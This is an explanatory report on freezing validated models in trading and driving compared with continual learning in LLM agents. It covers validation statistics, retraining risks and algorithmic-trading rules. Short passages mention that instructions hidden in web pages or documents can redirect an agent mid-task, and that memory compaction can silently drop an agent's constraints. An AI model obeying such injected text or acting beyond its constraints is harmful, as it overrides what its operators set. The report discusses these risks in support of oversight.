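# Freezing validated models in trading and driving, and continual learning in general AI agents

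## What is fixed when a model is frozen

A machine-learning model is a program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training sets these weights. In the most common method, an algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. After training, the operator can use the model without changing its weights again, and a model used this way is called frozen.

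Trading firms and makers of automated vehicles fit or train a model, test it, and settle on one version. They admit a changed version only through a release gate, which is the set of tests and sign-off it must pass before it enters use. A general AI agent, by contrast, is valued largely because it adapts. It consists of a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained to continue text, and software that lets it search files, run code or send messages to carry out a task. An agent can pick up a team's conventions during a job and write down what it found for the next one, and its developer may soon replace the underlying model with a newer one.

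Like the trading model, most agents run on frozen weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that builds up its own library of skills, attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating weights continually. The trading model and the agent must therefore differ in some other part of the system.

### What a validation result covers

Validation is the testing and review that decides whether one version of a model is fit for a stated use. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, describes it as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limitations are. According to the guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and using the model beyond that purpose adds uncertainty and risk. The guidance also says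 that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. It does not bind banks. It describes validation for statistical models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that such models are novel and changing quickly.

The "stated use" includes an operating domain, meaning the conditions that the system's validation covers. For a trading model these might be shares in large US companies, normal market hours and orders below a certain size. In driving this is usually called the "operational design domain", and it might cover the streets of one city at moderate speeds without snow. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental body for transport policy, uses "automated vehicle" mainly for vehicles that need no human driver within such designated domains. The test results don't show how well a system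 works outside its domain, so a car that passed in dry weather may or may not drive well in snow.

A validation result also applies only to the version tested. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a guidance document from the UN body that hosts the world forum for vehicle rules, recommends validating AI systems before deployment. It also recommends that the maker return to certification before releasing a software update that would significantly modify a certified function.

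### The deployed system as a policy

A compact notation helps to show which parts of a system a validation result depends on. Write the deployed system as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation:

a ~ π( · | x, m, s; θ )

Here a is the action, x the current input, m the stored memory, s the scaffold and θ the weights. The scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, tools and permissions, and the loop that runs it. The sign ~ means the system draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same situation may lead to different actions. For a trading model, x holds the latest prices and a is an order. For a vehicle, x comes from cameras and other sensors and a is a steering or braking movement. For an agent, x is the request and the conversation so far, and a may be a line of code, an email or a search.

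Research papers divide an agent into slightly different parts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) groups all retained experience outside the weights into a single term, the context, to compare just two routes by which experience can affect behaviour. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, keeps memory as a separate term and adds a rule for how it changes. In this report's notation, the rule is m′ = U(m, x, a, y), where the new memory m′ depends on the old memory m, the input x, the action taken a and the feedback y.

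The scaffold deserves its own letter because it processes both the model's input and its output. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), one function shortens or summarises the history of a task until it fits into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The model then generates text, and a second function, the parser, extracts an executable command from it. If the model generates "delete the draft", one parser deletes the file at once while another prompts the user to confirm, even though the model's weights are identical in both systems.

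Validation can now take a more exact form. Let V be the score that the system earns over situations from the operating domain D, and let a zero mark the state of each part on the day of the test. A pass supports the claim

V(θ₀, m₀, s₀; D₀) ≥ c

where c is the level that the reviewers accept. Actual validations use several scores, and some of them concern rare events such as crashes rather than averages, but the form of the claim is the same. The evidence is about a combination of parts, and θ₀ is one of them.

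### Five things that can change after the test

1. The weights, θ. A developer may install new ones, or the system may alter its own as it runs. Freezing rules out the second, and rules out the first for as long as the version stays in service.

2. The memory, m. Agent memory is information that an agent writes down in one task and reads in later ones. It can shrink as well as grow. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback on frozen weights, cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction, the shortening of a record to save space, lost 60% of the facts held in an agent's context. The upkeep of that memory also dropped constraints on behaviour without any signal. An agent with a standing instruction never to write to a client directly could lose it in this way, with every weight in place.

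3. The current input, x. This changes at every step by design, and validation allows for it as long as new inputs resemble those in the domain. Text raises a difficulty that prices do not. A web page or an attached document can contain instructions, and an agent that reads them may take up a different aim for the rest of the task.

4. The scaffold, s. An operator may connect a payment tool, widen a permission or rewrite the standing instructions, all without retraining anything.

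5. The outside world, which the policy does not contain but which determines what its actions bring about. Drift is a change in the world that makes a fixed model's past test results less informative. It need not be visible in the input: a trading model may see the same prices as last year and send the same order, and fare worse because its competitors now react faster. In driving, the International Transport Forum warns, a changed environment may cause a cluster of crashes with one common cause, which a forecast built on independent failures would be unlikely to predict.

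Freezing the weights fixes only the first item on this list. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured some of the effect the other items can have. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code repository, operating one suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing faulty queries to one database. They scored each task before the system could adapt to it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. On average, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts with no adaptation, 49.4% with frozen weights and a record of its past attempts in the context, and 51.6% with both that record and weight updates.

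The 49.4% figure comes from the best of four methods for choosing which attempts to keep, and the system made sixteen parallel attempts at a time, far more practice than most users would supply. Even so, someone who looked only at the weights would miss nearly all of the change. They would also miss that the agents got worse in one respect, since those with a record of past attempts often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying the result. A tester who examined the model with an empty context would have found more failures and more checking than the system showed with that record.

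Medical device regulators met a version of this problem earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An agent with frozen weights can fail both conditions, because it samples its outputs at random and its memory changes with use. If memory is counted as part of the input, the function from input to output stays the same, and the agent is formally still locked. But the possible inputs then include every set of notes the agent might ever write, and testers have not sampled those.

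A system can also freeze one model and keep training another component. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes Memento, which leaves its language model's weights unchanged but trains, during operation, a separate rule for choosing which past cases to retrieve for that model. A claim that Memento runs on "frozen weights" would be true only of the language model.

### Adaptation between versions and during use

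The terms for adaptation are easily confused, partly because different fields use them differently. It helps to ask which part of the system changes and whether anyone tests the change before it takes effect.

Recalibration means re-estimating a model's parameters on newer data while keeping its structure the same. For example, a bank may value options with a formula that has volatility, the size of a price's usual swings, as a parameter. Overnight, a program re-estimates volatility from the latest prices, and in the morning the bank runs the same formula with the new estimate. The Federal Reserve lists recalibration as a possible response when a model doesn't perform as expected, alongside redevelopment, which reopens the model's design.

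Retraining produces new weights through a fresh or continued training run, away from live use. For example, a vehicle maker collects logs from its fleet, picks out the situations its driving network handled badly, and trains on them to produce a candidate for the next release. The FDA paper distinguishes two stages that also apply here. In the learning stage, the developer works out how the algorithm should change, and in the update stage, the new version enters use. A release gate fits between them.

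Online learning removes that interval. The model changes its weights from live data during use, with no separate validation of each change. If a model that quotes prices to buyers and sellers updates its weights after every trade, then after a thousand trades it has changed them a thousand times since anyone last tested it. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, uses the term more broadly for any setting in which predictions, feedback and updates alternate, whether the updates go into the weights or into stored information. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with trading and driving because it picks out the case in which the weights never stay fixed long enough to be tested.

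The same distinction has come up in vehicle regulation. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, show that the UN working party on automated vehicles heard in 2021 that continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet, was an unresolved issue. If a manufacturer retrains the model for the whole fleet, every car can run the same tested version, but if each car learns for itself, the cars soon run different versions.

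In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text or data in its current input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a user pastes in three invoices rewritten in a house format and a fourth raw one, and the assistant returns the fourth in the same format. The effect lasts as long as the examples remain in the input, so the next conversation begins without them unless another part of the system saves them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) starts from the observation that existing models cannot transfer what they learn this way into their long-term weights.

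Continual learning is the gaining of new knowledge or skill over a long period of use, by changed weights or by stored information. An agent that works for a financial adviser might note that a client refuses tobacco shares and wants reports in euros, and read the note again a month later. The term is older than such agents. As *Continual Learning Exam* recounts, work on neural networks in 1989 showed that training on one task after another could overwrite what the network had learned before, and for that reason definitions of continual learning usually require that the learner keep its useful earlier abilities. The benchmark writes the process as a joint update. With e for the available experience, and adapted to the letters above, it is

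(θ′, m′) = U(θ, m, e)

and on frozen weights it reduces to (θ, m′). *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts methods along the same line, into parametric updates, which alter the model itself, and non-parametric ones, which alter the information available to it. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold on its benchmark, all with frozen weights, so everything that those systems carried from one task to the next lay outside the model.

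A runtime limit works differently from a release gate. It is a check outside the model that blocks or stops actions beyond set bounds, whatever the model has learned. Examples are a cap on order size, a maximum speed, and a rule that a person must approve each payment before it is sent. Because the limit does not depend on θ or m, it can keep working when both have changed, provided that the agent cannot alter the limit and that the bounds cover the harmful action.

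The difference is one of degree. The bank in the example changes a number in its model every night, and developers of agents also replace weights between versions, after their own tests. But trading models and driving networks adapt mostly between versions, when a check can block a change before it takes effect, while agents do much of their adapting in the middle of a task or through notes that no one reviews before they take effect. Does a discipline built for systems that adapt mostly between versions suit systems that adapt during use?

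## What it costs to change a model, and what it costs to leave it alone

Trading firms and vehicle makers freeze their models because of the limits of testing, not because they distrust learning. A test measures only the version tested, and where the failures of interest are rare, the test may take too long to repeat for every new version. Whether the same reasoning suits agents depends on how much of the existing test evidence a change invalidates and how fast an unchanged model becomes less useful.

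### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure, and each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

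p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three for events that haven't yet occurred: after n trials without the event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. For example, a record of 100 operations without a death is compatible with any death rate up to about 3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

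In driving, the most serious failures are so rare that the rule requires an enormous number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one trial, the answer is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

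That figure assumes no deaths, and by the same reasoning a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Less serious events require far less driving. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is no higher. The same fleet could drive that far in a month. A maker can therefore rebuild its evidence about ordinary crashes soon after an update, but rebuilding its evidence about deaths would take years.

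All of these calculations treat p as a single number, which assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the conditions more fully, explaining that independent trials require the configuration to stay fixed and the system to return to the same starting state between trials.

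Trials can provide much weaker evidence if they depend on one another. Suppose an assistant handles 2,000 requests without a failure, in 100 conversations of 20 requests each, and any fault would spoil a whole conversation. There are then only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.15%. An agent that carries notes from one task to the next has the same problem, because it does not start each task from the same state.

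### What happens to the count when the weights change

Retraining gives the vehicle a new failure rate. Suppose a maker drives ten successive versions for 27.5 million miles each, with no deaths, and reports the total of 275 million. Let version i drive nᵢ miles with death rate pᵢ. The probability of a clean record over the whole period is approximately exp(−Σ nᵢpᵢ), so the record supports only the claim that

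Σ nᵢpᵢ ≤ 3

If all ten versions drove the same distance, this means their average rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The current version may be worse than average, and its own 27.5 million miles are only enough to show that its rate is at most 10.9 per 100 million, ten times the human benchmark.

A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it must finish before the next release. A maker that replaces its driving model every two months would need about 7,500 cars driving round the clock at the same speed to reach 275 million miles on each version.

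Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) write in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death during testing would require a redesign, which could make the test data obsolete. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that even for vehicles already in service, every software update, equipment change or expansion of the service area can make past crash data less predictive.

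One reason to be less strict is that, as Zhao and colleagues note, vehicles usually contain simple safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning, such as a monitor that stops the car. If these subsystems largely determine how often the vehicle fails seriously, that rate may stay roughly constant when the neural network changes. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because changing the network also changes the errors that the subsystems have to catch.

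### When old evidence can count for a new version

Discarding a car's entire driving record at every update seems excessive. Few engineers would call that record worthless after a one-line change to the entertainment system's code. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) find in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long assessed new hardware partly from the failure history of older systems, and that such arguments are harder to make for software.

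Any argument of this kind needs a belief that does not come from the new version's own record. Zhao and colleagues show how much such a belief can contribute, in the simpler case of a single version. Their assessor states a confidence θ, held before road testing, that the failure rate is already at or below some engineering goal ε. The method considers every probability distribution that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test. For a clean record, the number of miles needed to show a rate of at most p with 95% confidence is approximately

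n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. Let p be the human death rate and ε one-hundredth of it. An assessor who begins with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles, well below RAND's 275 million, while one who begins with θ = 0.1 needs 476 million. An assessor who begins at 95% needs no miles at all. The saving is only as sound as the reasons for θ.

For a change from version A to version B, the assessor needs some confidence φ that B is no worse than A. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) reviews earlier work that defined φ as the probability that B's failure rate is no higher than A's. Under that definition, beyond a certain point, more failure-free operation of A lowered the guaranteed confidence in B. The better A proves to be, the harder it is for B to match it, so the evidence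 begins to favour the possibility that B is worse.

Their remedy is a stronger premise called unconditional improvement. The probability that B is no worse than A is φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. Suppose engineers leave A unchanged and add an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle. The new system should then fail only in situations where A would have failed too, and 1 − φ covers the chance of a mistake in the design or the analysis.

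Under this premise, A's record can raise the guaranteed confidence in B on its first day to at most φ, however long A has run without failure. The formula for n applies again with φ in place of θ. With φ = 0.9 and the death rates used above, B would need about 69 million failure-free miles of its own to reach 95% confidence.

A change of surroundings can also make past tests count for less, even when the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

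Good records can reduce how much testing has to be repeated after a change. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes giving each item of safety evidence a version number and a list of its inputs, so that engineers can search for the items that depend on a changed part. A new camera might invalidate the camera's endurance tests and the fault analysis based on them, but not the brake tests. This method probably helps less when a driving network changes, because almost every test of the vehicle's behavior depends on the network's weights.

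Retraining also doesn't fit the premise of unconditional improvement well. Adding a monitor leaves the old behaviour in place, whereas retraining replaces it, and the new network can fail in situations the old one handled correctly.

### Why a small retraining can have effects elsewhere

In conventional software, an engineer who edits the parking code can often show that the motorway driving code never uses it. Neural networks lack this separation because the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

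The best-known result is that new training can overwrite what a network learned earlier. Researchers saw this in 1989, and it is now called catastrophic forgetting. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on handwritten digits two at a time, beginning with 0 and 1, without showing it the earlier digits again. Tested on all ten digits at the end, it scored 19.9%, against 97.9% for a network trained on all the digits together. A network that recognised only the last pair would score about 20%.

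This is an extreme case, because developers usually mix old examples into the new training data. That reduces forgetting, but developers have to know which old abilities to protect. A language model may lose some of what it learned in safety training.

A new version can also change many individual answers while its overall score stays the same, which engineers call prediction churn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the same procedure each time and varied only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Average accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on average, two classifiers disagreed on about 16% of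 the test images.

A developer who swapped one of these models for another could therefore lose correct answers on up to 8% of the images and gain about as many on others, while the score barely changed. A light update would probably change fewer answers, because each of the 50 models was trained from scratch. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger, already trained network 30 times from the same starting weights, which is closer to a routine retraining. Pairs of the resulting models still disagreed on 6.4% of the images.

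The same experiments demonstrate underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. On heavily pixelated images, the average accuracy of the 50 classifiers fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation of their accuracy rose to 2.4 percentage points, 24 times its value on ordinary photographs. A model's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Among the fine-tuned networks, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 1.9 points on images with severely altered contrast.

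A similar effect appeared in a system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease. Ten versions differed only in how their fine-tuning started. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

These results are a reason not to rely on a release gate that only compares the new version's average score with the old one's, because it can pass a model that behaves differently in precisely the conditions where data is scarce. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application requires. This is good advice, but it only protects behaviours that someone has thought to test.

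An update that fixes real faults can still make a system less reliable. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. If the same update introduces one fault that causes a failure every five years, it adds 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as the repairs prevent.

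### Retraining often and keeping the best backtest

Trading firms have a different problem with frequent retraining. They can backtest a candidate model in minutes by running it on past prices, and they can do this as often as they like. A firm that retrains every week and compares two variants each time will run about 100 backtests a year.

If none of the 100 variants has any skill, their standardised backtest scores (each result divided by its standard error) follow a normal distribution around zero. A single score above 1.64 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Among 100 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The best score would be about 2.5 on average, compared with about 1.5 for ten variants and 3.2 for 1,000.

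Bailey and López de Prado designed a correction for this in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They first estimate the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = σ · [(1 − g) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, g ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a standardised score. For N = 100, the expression in square brackets is 2.53. They then compare the observed ratio SR with this higher hurdle instead of with zero:

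DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(n − 1) / √(1 − S·SR + (K − 1)·SR²/4) )

Here, n is the number of returns, S is their skewness (negative when large losses are more common than large gains), and K is their kurtosis (higher when extreme returns are more frequent). The result, between 0 and 1, estimates the confidence that the strategy's true ratio exceeds SR₀.

A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns has a standardised score of about 3.4 when judged alone, which gives more than 99.9% confidence that its true ratio is above zero. If the firm picked it from 100 independent variants, the best of them would be expected to reach an annual ratio of about 1.1 by luck alone. Correcting for that selection lowers the confidence to about 80%, which most reviewers would consider weak.

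The correction depends on an accurate value of N. Ten similar variants should count as fewer than ten, but variants that a researcher tried and deleted should still count. A firm that keeps no record of its failed candidates therefore cannot make the correction properly. Similarly, if a vehicle maker retrains until some candidate passes a fixed set of test scenarios, the pass partly reflects selection.

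### What a frozen model loses

These reasons would favour leaving a validated model alone indefinitely if the world stayed as it was during the test, but drift makes that test less informative. An operator who monitors the inputs can see when situations that were rare during validation become common. But when familiar inputs start leading to different outcomes, the operator can see the change only after those outcomes arrive.

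The model may itself cause part of the drift. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. If the developer then retrains on those data, the next weights are

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss on D(θₜ)

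A firm might forecast the volume of shares traded at the close and size its own orders to match, which adds to the volume. If the volume comes out at 10 million shares plus half the forecast, a forecast of 10 million leads to a volume of 15 million. The firm retrains and forecasts 15 million, and the volume rises to 17.5 million. With further retraining, the forecast and the volume both approach 20 million, where the forecast is correct. But if the volume came out at 10 million plus 1.2 times the forecast, successive forecasts would be 10 million, 22 million and 36.4 million, and would keep growing.

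Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the deployed model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. The resulting model is the best fit to the data it generates, but not necessarily the best model the developer could have deployed.

A model's trades can affect prices, which weakens the evidence from a backtest, because the model was not trading when those prices formed. This also complicates retraining to correct drift, since each retraining may change the data again. Freezing the model keeps its influence steady.

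### How often to update

A simple calculation can combine the cost of validation with the cost of drift. It is this report's own illustration, and the sums of money in it are invented. Let each update cost c to validate. Suppose that a fresh version has no loss from drift, and that the loss per week then grows steadily at rate k, so that after t weeks it is kt. If the operator updates every T weeks, the loss over one interval adds up to kT²/2. Adding c and dividing by T gives the average cost per week:

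C(T) = c/T + kT/2

The first term falls as updates become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative −c/T² + k/2 to zero gives the cheapest interval and the cost at that interval:

T = √(2c/k), C = √(2ck)

| | Expensive validation, slow drift | Cheap validation, fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| Validation cost per update, c | $8 million | $50,000 |
| Weekly growth of the weekly loss, k | $40,000 | $100,000 |
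| Cheapest interval, T | 20 weeks | 1 week |
| Average weekly cost at that interval | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Average weekly cost if updated every week | about $8 million | $100,000 |
| Average weekly cost if updated every 20 weeks | $800,000 | about $1 million |

Long freezes suit the left-hand column but not the right-hand one, and using either column's schedule for the other multiplies the cost by about ten. But an interval twice or half the ideal length raises the average cost by only 25%, so an operator needs only rough estimates of c and k. The best interval grows with the square root of the validation cost, so it doubles only when validation becomes four times as expensive.

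The formula leaves out rare catastrophes. Suppose each new version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected cost is $1 million per update, and adding it to c in the right-hand column lengthens the best interval from one week to about 4.6 weeks. Even this understates the problem, because averaging assumes that the loss can be spread over many updates. It can't be if the accident bankrupts the firm or kills people. Leaving a model unchanged can also lead to catastrophe, for example when the market changes suddenly, and a steady k does not represent that risk.

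The formula also assumes that every update removes the accumulated loss, but some updates make things worse. If one in ten adds a loss of $1 million a week, and the operator needs half a week to notice and restore the old version, the expected extra cost is $50,000 per update. In the right-hand column, this doubles c, and the best interval becomes 1.4 weeks. Being able to restore the old version quickly and reliably therefore makes frequent updates cheaper, but it doesn't help with harm that is already irreversible when someone notices it.

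Finally, the time between updates limits how much can be learned about a version while it is in service. Suppose a service handles 100,000 independent requests a week and changes its weights every week. If a version has no failures during its week, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. To support a stronger claim, the operator needs evidence from before the release or an argument that the records of older versions apply to the new one.

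## How trading models are approved, limited and replaced

In the EU, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. The UK has its own version. RTS 6 requires the firm to test and approve certain changes and to keep limits around the algorithm that apply whatever the algorithm does, but it does not require the firm to freeze a model.

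A pension fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company without pushing down the price might use a broker's algorithm that spreads the sale over a day. A machine-learning model forecasts the trading volume for each part of the day. Conventional code then splits the fund's "parent order" into hundreds of smaller "child orders" and sends more of them when the forecast volume is high. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a private standards body for financial markets, describes an algorithm of this kind. It reports that trading firms most often use AI in small modules like this forecast, inside larger systems that people supervise.

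### From development to the first live orders

Under the European Commission's rules, the firm must have clear methods for developing and testing the algorithm before deploying it. These methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in stressed markets and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must run most of these tests in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It also runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm processes the exchange's data properly and that its orders interact as intended with the system that matches buyers and sellers. The conformance test doesn't check the accuracy of the algorithm's forecasts, such as its forecast of trading volume.

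How much the other tests prove depends on the market conditions they include. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade on their own account. Some simulated invented scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and others did both. A few quickly added each new episode of stress to their test data. Other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few scenarios.

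A person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment. Simulation leaves out much of the market's reaction to the algorithm's orders, so the first live orders serve as a further test. RTS 6 requires the firm to set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. The firm might start the selling algorithm with the shares of five companies, orders of up to €20,000 each, and one exchange.

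The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and closely examined small pilot trades. Many firms put an established algorithm through the same review as a new algorithm when they moved it to a new market. In effect, they treated the new market as outside the operating domain of the earlier validation.

A trader's approval of each order doesn't exempt an algorithm from these rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains this in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). If a program sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, the firm is trading by algorithm even when a person must authorise the order first. A program that only alerts a trader to an investment opportunity is exempt, provided no algorithm then executes the trade.

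### Limits that apply whatever the model predicts

Once the algorithm is live, its orders must pass checks that do not depend on the volume forecast. RTS 6 prescribes the types of limit, and the firm sets their values. The right-hand column below gives an example of an error each limit could miss.

| Limit | What it stops | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order far from the permitted price range | Too many orders at normal prices |
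| Maximum order value or volume | One unusually large order | Thousands of small orders |
| Message limit | A burst of new, changed or cancelled orders | A position that builds up slowly |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats more than a set number of times | One bad decision early in the count |
| Market and credit risk limits | Exposure beyond a set amount | Repeated losses below that amount |

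An execution throttle switches the trading system off after a set number of repetitions, until a designated staff member switches it back on. ESMA expects firms, in principle, to apply all the prescribed pre-trade controls to every instrument they trade by algorithm. It also expects size limits on both parent and child orders, because a program can split an oversized order into pieces that each look normal.

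ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders that an order is close to a limit and can be overridden, from hard blocks, which stop the order. Traders may not get round a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order. The firm's risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to a hard block's settings. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

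These limits restrict the model from outside. FMSB describes them as gateway controls that every output must pass before it reaches the market. All ten firms in the FCA review had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The trader in charge or independent risk staff must also watch the trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. The firm needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If the selling algorithm stops after 300,000 shares, the broker still has to decide what to do with the other 200,000, so RTS 6 requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

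The US rule relies more on limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must generally have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, review their effectiveness every year, and have its chief executive certify them.

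Unlike RTS 6, the Market Access Rule doesn't set out a development and testing procedure for each algorithm. A firm could retrain the volume model every minute, and the same thresholds would still apply to its orders. They would cap the damage from a bad forecast, but they wouldn't show whether the forecast had become worse, because a model can sell shares at slightly poor prices all year without breaking any limit.

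### Which changes need another test

RTS 6 requires a firm to repeat testing and authorisation before a "substantial update" to an algorithm. The firm must also review any "material change" to the live trading environment before making it, and the depth of the review depends on the size of the change. It must record when it made each material change to the software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. The regulation gives no numerical threshold for either term, so firms must decide which changes count.

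ESMA treats the two terms together and defines them broadly, as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, different risk thresholds, a replaced data feed, and retrained or modified machine-learning components. ESMA calls it good practice to "consider" retesting for such changes. This leaves some doubt about whether a firm must test a retrained model. Almost any retraining may alter behaviour, which would make a test necessary under ESMA's definition, but a firm might read "consider" as permission to skip it.

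If the broker retrains its volume model every month on the latest data, it would be hard to argue that this isn't a material change under ESMA's definition. But the broker might also re-estimate one number each night, the share of the day's volume that it expects in the last half-hour. Testing the whole algorithm every night because this number moved from 20% to 20.2% would seem excessive.

ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one has tested. If each night's recalibration raises the expected share of late trading by 1% of its current value, a share of 20% grows to more than 24% after 20 trading days (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22), although no single night's change looks important. If the nightly changes were instead independent and equally likely to go up or down, the total change would typically be only about √20 × 1% ≈ 4.5% of the starting value.

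A firm that compares each version with the previous night's would see a 1% difference every time. If it instead compares each version with the last one it tested, and retests whenever the difference exceeds 5%, the steady increase triggers a test on the fifth night. The second method still allows frequent recalibration, but it limits how far the algorithm can move from the last tested version. For a neural network, the firm would also need to compare versions on a fixed set of difficult cases, because prediction churn makes a single percentage insufficient.

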